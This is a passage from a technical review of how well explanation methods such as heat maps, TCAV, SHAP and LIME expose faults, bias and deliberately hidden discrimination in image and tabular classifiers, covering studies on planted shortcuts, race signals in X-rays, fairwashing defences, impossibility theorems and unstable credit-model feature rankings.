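Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a fault when the tester doesn't know what to look for. Their unknown-fault measure compares the maps from faulty and sound networks, and by the paper's definition, only high similarity means that a warning is unlikely. The maps were very similar for guided backpropagation (0.75), which supports the conclusion. The other three methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39, which the paper counts as weak similarity, so their results don't support it.

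These results also don't show that a tester would notice the fault. As in the random-weights test, a low SSIM may only reflect how noisy the maps are. Two sound networks trained from different random starting weights might also score about 0.37. The researchers trained five networks of each kind, so they could have made that comparison, but the paper doesn't report it. A tester also usually has just one network, and its map may not look wrong even if it differs from a sound network's map.

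The false-alarm results are better evidence for their pessimism. A faulty network's map should differ most from a sound network's at the tag. For three of the four methods, however, adding the tag made the two maps more alike, raising the similarity from 0.35–0.39 to 0.51–0.55.

The unknown-fault measure also assumes that the tester has no images with the tag, which makes the case especially difficult. Someone can be unaware of a fault and still have images that show it, like the researchers who found the copyright tag on the horse photographs.

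### A classifier that reads explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, got a more hopeful result by replacing the human reader with a second classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the second classifier to tell faulty networks from sound ones using explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each.

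They derive the score from information theory. With equal numbers of explanations from faulty and sound networks, an ideal classifier's average loss, measured in bits, would be

loss = 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if both kinds of network produce the same explanations, and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Their classifiers were not accurate enough for this formula to hold, so the Explainer Divergence Score is simply the share of correct answers, with 0.5 for guessing.

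The table gives the scores for integrated gradients maps. The "unrelated images" neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class it was planted in.

| Planted signal | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unrelated images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

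With the 3D shapes, the classifier could identify a faulty network almost every time from the map for an image that had nothing to do with the fault. The maps therefore contained information about the fault, even though Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of it.

This doesn't give a tester a way to find an unknown fault, because the classifier learned from 140 networks, half of which had that same fault. A tester would have to suspect the fault already to build such a training set, and it would take far less work to add the signal to some images and compute the spurious score. The experiments also used toy images, and faults in X-ray networks may leave fainter traces.

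Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the unknown-fault measure. When they replaced the heat maps with pure noise, the measure was 0.996, compared with 0.991 for artificial maps designed to be ideal, so it could not distinguish useless maps from informative ones. But Adebayo and colleagues report an SSIM below 0.00023 for two random images. The difference may come from scaling, because any two maps have an SSIM close to 1 if their scores are tiny compared with the constant in the SSIM formula. The problem may be partly in how Cardozo and colleagues computed SSIM.

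### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't produce heat maps. One was TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept chosen by the user. To test the tag, the user collects images with and without it and fits a linear classifier that separates them by the activity h in one of the network's layers. The classifier's weights, v, give a direction in that layer that represents the tag. For each image, TCAV then computes

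sensitivity = ∇ₕf · v,

which is the rate at which the class score f rises as h moves in that direction. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving towards the tag raises the score.

The other kind used influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected a prediction. If the most influential images for a tagged X-ray also have tags, the network may rely on the tag.

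TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur, and it appeared less prone to false alarms than the heat maps. When the researchers tested only parts of the hand, such as the wrist, the results did not differ significantly between networks with and without the fault, so a user who didn't think to test the tag would have learned nothing about it. The researchers also tried to find concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but this isolated the tag in only 25% of examples. *Mask of Truth* describes a similar problem with methods for detecting bias in medical images, which often look for one type of bias and need prior knowledge of it.

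Other explanations have exposed planted marks in chest X-rays. *Attri-Net* (2024) introduced a classifier designed to be interpretable, which produces a typical image for each diagnosis. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to training X-rays of people with enlarged hearts, and the text was clearly legible in the image for that diagnosis. It also appeared faintly in the image for edema (excess fluid), where they had not planted it. They suggest this happened because the two conditions often occur together, so the text would also help predict edema.

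In *DeCoDEx* (2024), researchers placed a black dot in the centre of most X-rays of people with fluid around the lungs and a minority of X-rays of healthy people. They then generated altered X-rays meant to show what would change the classifier's decision. The standard method mostly changed the dot. The dot was visible, and the researchers knew to look for it.

### The 200-person study

Participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues judged a dog-breed classifier, not one for X-rays. About half had trained a machine-learning model. They saw the classifier's predictions with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or no explanation, and the researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

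| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group conclusively rejected the faulty classifier. With a warning, only the TCAV users did, giving it a median rating of 2. This fits the other results, since TCAV can test a tag directly once someone suspects it. A concept-based method did worst overall in the experiments by Cardozo and colleagues, scoring between 0.57 and 0.74. That method was not TCAV, but the contrast suggests that an explanation can contain less information and still be easier for people to use.

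The ratings also suggest that explanations helped a little even without a warning. People who saw no explanation gave both classifiers a median rating of 4. Among those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median was 4 for the sound classifier and 3 for the faulty one. The paper marks the lower ratings of the faulty classifier as statistically significant. A median of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying the classifier, but it might prompt further tests. Influential images also lowered the sound classifier's median to 3, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the two classifiers apart.

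### Data scientists and clinicians

More experience doesn't solve the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists each examine a model that predicted from US census data whether people earned over $50,000. Five used SHAP importance plots. The other six had a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, so a plot can show each function exactly.

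The researchers had planted several problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed this. Three noticed that two columns recorded the same information about education. This duplication divides the importance between the columns, so each looks less important. One noticed that the same kind of employer appeared under three different names.

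Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed. Many favoured deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious or when the researchers had made the explanations nonsensical. More experienced data scientists did this less often. Some participants trusted the plots partly because the tools were publicly available, which has no bearing on whether the model is sound.

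*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger, randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They also saw predictions from a standard model and from a systematically biased one, and half of them saw heat maps with the predictions.

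| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, adding heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but even 7.2 points would not have made up for the accuracy lost by using the biased model.

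The heat maps showed signs of the bias by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To benefit from this, a clinician had to recognise what the highlighted area meant, realise that it was irrelevant to the diagnosis and discount the prediction. Clinicians had plenty of other information about each patient, but the maps did not lead them to use it enough.

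Newer trials give little reason to expect better results from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw AI predictions. Adding SmoothGrad maps brought it to 88.5%, but that further increase was not statistically significant. The review also describes a randomised comparison of LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and generated counterfactual images among 118 people without medical expertise. Counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but those ratings don't show whether people could spot a faulty model.

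*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found a benefit, but it tested only cases where the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, any display that persuades people to follow the advice will improve their accuracy, but the same display could be harmful when the advice is wrong.

### Signals that have no location

A heat map also can't locate a signal that has no particular place in the image, such as the contrast differences in the COVID-19 X-rays. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found such a signal that nobody had planted. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally consider almost impossible. The AUROC on chest X-rays was 0.91 to 0.99, including on X-rays from other hospitals. Predicting race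 from body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and using a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave no more than 0.65.

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, describes how five radiologists examined heat maps made with Grad-CAM. The maps did not consistently highlight any region. When the researchers covered the highlighted areas, accuracy fell, but the AUROC was still at least 0.67. The drop suggests the highlighted areas mattered to some extent, but large rectangles also make an X-ray look strange, and the study doesn't report covering random areas of the same size for comparison.

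They also divided each X-ray into nine squares. New networks trained with any one square blacked out scored 0.90 or 0.91. Networks trained on only one square scored 0.87 or 0.88 if it came from the top row, and 0.60 if it was the bottom middle one. These results show that most parts of the image contain enough information to predict race, but not which parts the original network used, because these networks were trained separately.

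A heat map may be of little use even if it is faithful. Suppose nine regions each carry the same signal and a network averages them. An accurate attribution gives each region one ninth of the score, so the map is evenly bright. If the network instead takes the largest of the nine equal values, covering any one region does not change the output, even though the output depends entirely on the signal.

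The signal also survived severe changes to the whole image. After the researchers filtered out everything but fine detail, radiologists could not tell that some of the images were X-rays, but networks trained on them still predicted race well. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues investigated whether the signal lies in how many pixels have each level of brightness, in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023). Shuffling the pixels does not change these counts, so if a network used only the counts, there would be no particular region for a heat map to highlight.

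*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) offers a partial explanation for why networks can predict a patient's race, linking it to how the X-rays are taken. Gichoya and colleagues had found that networks could still predict race when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, so differences between hospitals are an unlikely explanation. But settings can also vary between patients on the same machine.

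Heat maps can be more useful for the same task on another type of image. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, which used magnetic resonance images of the heart, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts outside the heart. The researchers checked this by removing the heart from the images, and accuracy remained high. When they cropped the images tightly around the heart, accuracy fell.

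None of this shows that a network trained to diagnose disease uses race to do so. Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from the network's internal activity. The AUROC for Black patients was 0.86, so the network contained information about race, but its disease predictions may not have depended on it. Gichoya and colleagues recommend checking a model's performance separately by race, sex and age. This can reveal unequal error rates even if nobody knows which part of the image causes them.

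## Shapley values and a discriminatory classifier built to look harmless

Adebayo and colleagues planted faults in their classifiers but did not try to conceal them. A company that wants approval for an unfair model might try to hide the unfairness. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a classifier that labelled real defendants as high or low risk of reoffending almost entirely by race. LIME and SHAP usually ranked a meaningless feature as the most important in its predictions.

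### How SHAP divides a prediction

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's earnings when the amount each member adds depends on who else is on the team. Each member receives the average of what they add when they join, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned this rule into SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), with features as the members and the model's score as the earnings.

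Let v(S) be the score when only the features in S are known. Suppose a loan model has two features and its score is 0 with neither known, 6 with income alone, 2 with savings alone and 10 with both. If income becomes known first, it adds 6 and savings then adds 4. If savings becomes known first, it adds 2 and income then adds 8. The averages are 7 for income and 3 for savings, which add up to 10.

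For d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only this division meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the prediction with no features known. A feature that is missing from the input must score 0. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, that feature's score must not fall. LIME, with its usual settings, can break the first condition, the third or both.

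Twenty features have about a million combinations and forty have about a trillion, so software usually works from a sample. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to altered copies of the input, as LIME does, but gives a copy with k of its d features present the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ],

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. With four features, a copy has weight 1/4 if one or three are present and 1/8 if two are. The formula gives infinite weight to the copies with no features or all of them, which forces the scores to add up. With these weights, a regression on every combination returns the exact Shapley values. The tester therefore has no kernel width to choose, but still has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent.

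### What an absent feature means

Most models need a value in every column, so SHAP has to fill in the missing ones. Independent replacement uses values from other rows, regardless of the known features. Conditional replacement uses only values that occur together with the known features. If a patient is pregnant and her age is missing, independent replacement may fill in 80, while conditional replacement uses only the ages of pregnant patients.

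*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this matters with a very small example. The model is f = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. For the input (1, 1), the average outputs are as follows:

| Known features | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
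| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With independent replacement, x₁ adds 0.5 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. With conditional replacement, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.25.

Independent replacement shows how the output changes when someone changes one entry and leaves the others alone. Changing x₂ has no effect. With conditional replacement, we measure how much we can learn about the output from a feature's value. Anyone who learns that x₂ is 1 can work out that the output is 1, just as they could from x₁.

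Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement, but they used independent replacement as an approximation because it is much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent replacement is the right definition. A model's inputs cause its output, so finding out what an input does requires changing it. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by making it more conditional.

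Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults at LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and then moved each applicant's features to their average values, starting with the highest-scored. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked features by scores from independent replacement. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model that score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its average, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature moves to its average. The result is still a fair illustration of what a rejected applicant would want to know.

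Conditional replacement did better in their other example. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes, and trained a model that tends to rely on one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 because they share credit with genes that the model ignored. A biologist looking for causes would prefer that, but it could badly mislead someone testing the model. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths using four features, none of them body-mass index, conditional replacement still gave body-mass index a substantial score.

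If a lender removes the race column but keeps postcodes, independent replacement will give race a score of 0, but conditional replacement probably will not. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to detect models that discriminate through correlated features. But a tester cannot tell from a high conditional score for race whether the model uses race itself, a stand-in for it, or a legitimate feature that happens to correlate with it.

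*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both kinds of replacement. Conditional replacement requires another model of how the features are related, which may be wrong. Independent replacement requires the model's output on off-distribution inputs, such as (0, 1) in the example above, a combination that never occurs. The training data doesn't determine what a model does with such inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit that.

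### The COMPAS experiment

COMPAS is a commercial tool that gives US courts a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica collected data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and Slack and colleagues used 6,172 of these records, 51.4% of them for African-American defendants. Their biased rule predicted "high risk" for every African-American defendant and "low risk" for everyone else.

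They then built a classifier that followed this rule only when an input looked like a real person's record. When an input looked artificial, the classifier ignored race and used a column of random zeros and ones that the researchers had added to the data. A second model, trained to recognise artificial inputs, decided which rule to apply. LIME adds random noise to the entries in a table, and SHAP combines values from different rows, so both can produce impossible records, such as a 19-year-old with forty years of criminal history. Because both methods test a model almost entirely on artificial inputs, their scores mostly described the harmless rule.

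Slack and colleagues repeated the experiment on data about crime in US communities, where the biased rule used the racial make-up of each community, and on German credit data, where it used gender. They built separate classifiers to deceive LIME and SHAP. The table shows how often the explanation no longer ranked the sensitive feature first, and how often the classifier still matched the biased rule's decision on held-out data.

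| Data | Lost first place, LIME | Lost first place, SHAP | Same decision, LIME version | Same decision, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the random column's went from 0 to 0.42. The deception worked less well against SHAP. When the harmless rule combined two random columns, race lost first place in only 67% of the COMPAS explanations, so an auditor who read a few would probably have seen race at the top of at least one. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the condition that SHAP scores add up, which tends to spread credit over several features. The classifier built to deceive SHAP was also less consistently biased, departing from the biased rule in a quarter of cases on the crime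 data.

Changing LIME's kernel width or distance measure did not help expose the discrimination, nor did changing the number of baseline rows for SHAP from 10 to 5 or 15. Switching methods sometimes did, because the classifiers built to look harmless under LIME failed to do so under SHAP. An auditor could therefore benefit from not announcing the method in advance.

A tester could have found the bias without any explanation method by counting predictions by race, because the version built to fool LIME predicted "high risk" for every African-American defendant in the test set and for nobody else. Real discrimination is usually subtler. When two groups' results differ moderately, the developer can attribute the gap to other differences between the groups, and testers may use LIME or SHAP to check that claim. The experiment shows that these methods cannot settle the question if the developer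 is dishonest.

### Defences against a dishonest developer

In principle, conditional replacement would prevent this deception. It averages the model's output only over inputs that can occur, so two classifiers that agree on all of those inputs get identical scores, even if they differ on others. But the auditor has to estimate which combinations of feature values can occur, and can no longer tell from the scores whether the model uses the race column.

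Other defences keep independent replacement but make the artificial inputs more realistic or discard the suspicious ones. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, compare the model's answer to each artificial input with its answers to the most similar real people. Each answer gets the score

distance to neighbours with the other answer / (that distance + distance to neighbours with the same answer).

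Suppose the model classifies an artificial defendant as low risk. If the nearby real defendants classified as low risk are at distance 3 and those classified as high risk are at distance 1, the score is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, which is suspiciously low. If low scores are much more common among artificial inputs than among real ones, the model is probably deceptive. An auditor can also discard the low-scoring inputs, draw new ones and recompute the explanation.

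Tested on the same three datasets, the defence put race back among the top features for COMPAS. Carmichael and Scheirer used a rank correlation to measure how well LIME's rankings matched the features the classifier really used. Deception with two random columns lowered the correlation from 0.31 to 0.10, and the defence restored it to 0.31.

Detection also worked in every case, but the margin was small for LIME. The measure of suspicion reached 0.11 for an honest classifier and was 0.12 for the least conspicuous deceptive one, so an auditor would have had to set the threshold almost exactly right. For SHAP, any threshold from 0 to 0.12 worked. These figures come from only three honest and five deceptive classifiers per method, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. An honest model can also behave oddly on unnatural inputs just because its training data contained none.

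Carmichael and Scheirer describe several earlier defences, including a version of SHAP that draws its replacement values from similar people and a version of LIME that applies expert-written rules about which inputs are possible. *SHLIME* (2025) repeats the COMPAS experiment and tests combinations of LIME and SHAP. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) derives limits on how much scores can change when the model changes by a given amount. These limits offer little protection here, because a developer can make a deceptive classifier differ from the biased rule as much as they like on inputs that never occur.

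Measures of explanation quality don't reliably expose the deception either. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) rebuilt the deceptive classifiers and tested whether such measures scored the correct explanation above misleading ones. A measure called AXE always did. PGI, which alters the features an explanation ranks highly and measures how much the prediction changes, sometimes scored a misleading explanation higher. This is unsurprising, because PGI also relies on altered inputs.

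"Fairwashing" means using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when the public can see all the predictions, if the auditor relies on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) likewise concludes that nobody can eliminate fairwashing. Some manipulations don't depend on unnatural inputs. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) proves that Shapley values cannot detect certain rearrangements of a model's outputs, and *The Unseen Hand* (2026) extends this work to fairness audits.

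How much this matters depends on who supplies the explanation. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a blog post about a talk, separates cooperative settings, where the people providing and using an explanation both want it to be accurate, from adversarial ones. The speaker thinks it is hardly worth trying to guarantee good explanations in adversarial settings. For example, a lender has little reason to reveal why it turned someone down, since applicants could then change just enough to be accepted. A tester who works for the developer is usually in a cooperative setting and need not worry much about a classifier like the one Slack and colleagues built. But SHAP can still mislead that tester about how the model behaves near one input.

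### A limit on what the scores can reveal

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which does not involve deception, treats reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. Suppose a tester wants to know whether small changes to one feature, near the input x, affect the output. One hypothesis is that the output stays the same, and the other is that it changes by at least some chosen amount. The tester sees only the scores, φ, and applies a rule to them, such as "call the model sensitive if the score is above 0.1". Let h(φ) be the probability that she calls the model sensitive. It can be any number from 0 to 1, because the rule may include a coin toss.

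Her guaranteed hit rate is the lowest value of h(φ) over all the sensitive models she might face. Her worst false-alarm rate is the highest value over all the insensitive ones. The theorem states that, whatever her rule,

guaranteed hit rate ≤ worst false-alarm rate.

Someone who ignored the explanation and called 70% of models sensitive at random would give that label to 70% of the sensitive models and 70% of the insensitive ones, so the scores cannot guarantee better results than guessing. The same argument applies to other questions about local behaviour, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's score.

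The result assumes that the method is complete, meaning that its scores add up, and linear, meaning that when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, the method scores each feature by its own function. It also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the region the tester is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour inside that region doesn't fix its behaviour outside. Neural networks easily satisfy this last condition.

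The proof constructs a sensitive and an insensitive model that get the same scores. In an example with one feature, the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the tester asks about the region from 0.9 to 1.1. In that region, the insensitive model always outputs 0 and the sensitive model outputs x − 1, so both output 0 at x = 1. Below the region, each model's output falls in a straight line to −5 at x = 0. By completeness, both models get a score of 0 − (−5) = 5.

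A rule that depends only on the score must treat the two models alike. If it classifies both as sensitive, it is right about the steep one but wrong about the flat one. The same construction can produce any score other than 5 by changing the output at x = 0. For several features, each model can be a sum of one-feature functions, with the construction repeated for each. Because of linearity, adjusting one function doesn't change the scores of the other features.

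The models need not look artificial. Bilodeau and colleagues give a family of simple polynomials that includes

f(x) = x² − x.

For f(x) = x² − x with baseline 0 and input 1, SHAP and integrated gradients both give the only feature a score of 0, because f(1) − f(0) = 0. But the slope, 2x − 1, is 1 at the input, and raising x to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11. The function x − x² also gets a score of 0, though its slope at the input is −1, and so does a function that always returns 0. A loan applicant who saw only the score could not tell whether raising x would help, hurt or do nothing.

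Later papers sometimes describe the theorem inaccurately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents it as a result about complex models with many linear pieces, although two pieces outside the region are enough. Sarpong and Commey write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity. The theorem concerns what a tester can learn from methods that satisfy both. *VARSHAP* (2025) describes the result accurately and proposes an alternative to SHAP that depends more on the model's behaviour near the input.

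For SHAP, the theorem covers only independent replacement. Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional version to future work, but it has the same problem in the polynomial example. That example has a single feature, so there is nothing to condition on, and both versions give a score of 0 if the data consist of zeros and ones.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients because they aren't complete. They give the slope in all three examples above, but *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out a problem with using them on models whose output changes in steps, such as decision trees. The gradient of such a model is 0 almost everywhere, so a tester can't use it to judge how close the next step is.

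### Are the worst cases rare?

One could reply that a guarantee over all possible models is too much to ask. Training might rarely produce a network that is flat near an input and steep elsewhere in a way that makes the score misleading. A tester may also know enough about the model to rule out such cases. For instance, a tester who knows the model is linear can recover the slope βᵢ exactly from a score of βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), unless the feature is at its average.

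Bilodeau and colleagues concede that methods can do better in practice than a worst-case theorem suggests, but SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in their experiments on eight datasets. Noise alone does not explain this, because plain gradients did much better on the same questions for some of the tabular data. No method did well on the images, which makes it harder to attribute the poor results to completeness and linearity in particular.

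Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct queries, which would settle the polynomial example. At 0.9, 1 and 1.1, x² − x equals −0.09, 0 and 0.11, which distinguishes it from x − x² and from a constant. Without the limit on how quickly the output can change, a narrow spike could lie between two queries.

Testing the COMPAS classifier this way would have taken little computation. Race has only two values in the biased rule, so a tester would need just one more query for each of the roughly 620 held-out defendants, with the race entry changed. A record with one changed entry looks much more like a real person's than most of the inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the classifier would probably have kept using race, and the prediction would have flipped. The test would be less reliable if other columns were closely tied to race, because the edited record might then look artificial enough to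 trigger the harmless rule. A tester could avoid this problem by comparing real defendants of different races whose records are otherwise similar.

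## Credit models whose most important feature changes on retraining

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a US lender that refuses a loan to give the applicant the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes this duty. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal one. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose its own method of selecting reasons. In 2025 the regulator withdrew guidance that applied this duty to complex algorithms, but the duty remains in force.

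Suppose the lender's model uses monthly income and the debt-to-income ratio, the share of income that goes to debt payments. The two are closely linked. An applicant who earns $4,000 and pays $2,000 on debts has a ratio of 50%, and a raise to $5,000 would lower it to 40%. If the model refuses this applicant, the main reason could be the low income or the high ratio, and that reason can differ between two models that make identical decisions.

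### Permutation and split importance

Permutation importance is the increase in a model's error after a column is scrambled. The model reliance of Fisher and colleagues is the same except that it divides the error after scrambling by the error before. Permutation importance can be misleading when two columns carry the same information.

In a simplified dataset, 1 means risky and 0 means safe. Half the borrowers have a 1 for both income and debt ratio, and all of them default. The other half have a 0 for both, and all of them repay. The table shows four models that predict every borrower perfectly, with each model's average squared error after scrambling.

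| Model's output | Income scrambled | Debt ratio scrambled | Both scrambled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Debt ratio | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1 only if both are 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

For the first model, the scores correctly show that it ignores the debt ratio, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the debt ratio doesn't predict default. For the third, each column looks minor because when one is scrambled, the model can still get the information from the other. The last two models agree on every real borrower, yet their scores differ by a factor of two. Scrambling one column creates borrowers with a low income and a low debt ratio, who don't exist in this dataset, and the two models treat them differently. Scrambling the columns together, so that each pair stays intact, avoids this but doesn't show how much the model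 relies on each one.

Models built from decision trees offer another measure. A tree sorts borrowers with yes-or-no questions, called splits, such as whether income is below $3,000. Split importance counts the splits that use a feature or adds up the reduction in error they achieve. In the simplified dataset, predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a squared error of 0.25. One split on income removes all of it, so income scores 0.25 and the debt ratio scores 0. If the tree had split on the debt ratio first, the scores would be reversed. Both splits are equally good, so a tie-breaking rule or a random sample of rows determines which feature looks important.

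In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so the feature chosen first can keep its lead. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, estimate that it gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as a similar feature whose correlation with it is ρ. At ρ = 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3, or about 84 splits to 16. In their tests at that correlation, the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, so the formula greatly overstated the first feature's advantage.

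### Why no ranking fits every retrained model

Caraker and colleagues consider three properties that a feature ranking might have:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

Suppose training can produce two equally good models, one that scores income above the debt ratio and one that does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second model. But the second model scores the debt ratio higher, so the ranking is not faithful to it. Therefore, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

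Caraker and colleagues verified this proof with Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The proof assumes only that the two models exist. They show that such models exist when the features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping the two columns would not change the statistical pattern of the data. Swapping the columns that a good model reads then gives an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking. If the training procedure treats the two columns alike, each ranking occurs half the time.

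The estimates of how uneven the scores become depend on further assumptions about how boosted trees divide their splits. Lean confirms that the estimates follow from these assumptions, but not that real trees satisfy them.

Columns in real data are seldom interchangeable, and a high correlation is not enough to make them so. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and their ranking was stable.

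### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, and ranked each model's features by average absolute SHAP value. They called a dataset unstable if, for some pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, at least 3 of the 20 models ranked the two in the opposite order from the rest. They found that 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the others.

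The survey would count a dataset as unstable even if only two features near the bottom of the ranking swapped places, so the 68% isn't the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes, although they introduce it that way. They also call the figure a conservative lower bound, because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But the figure could also be too high, because a pair whose order reverses in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of being counted, and a dataset with 30 features has 435 pairs.

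Permutation importance was less stable than SHAP. Of the 435 pairs of features in a breast cancer dataset, 91% were unstable under permutation importance and 41% under SHAP.

How often retraining changes the order of features varies widely across the credit examples. Caraker and colleagues suggest that income and the debt ratio could each come first in about half of retrained models, but in their simulation the order of two features reversed only 8% of the time, even when their correlation was 0.99. In a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, whether an applicant's job ranked above having a telephone differed between models 40% of the time. Neither was among the four most important features, so this would rarely affect the main reason for a refusal.

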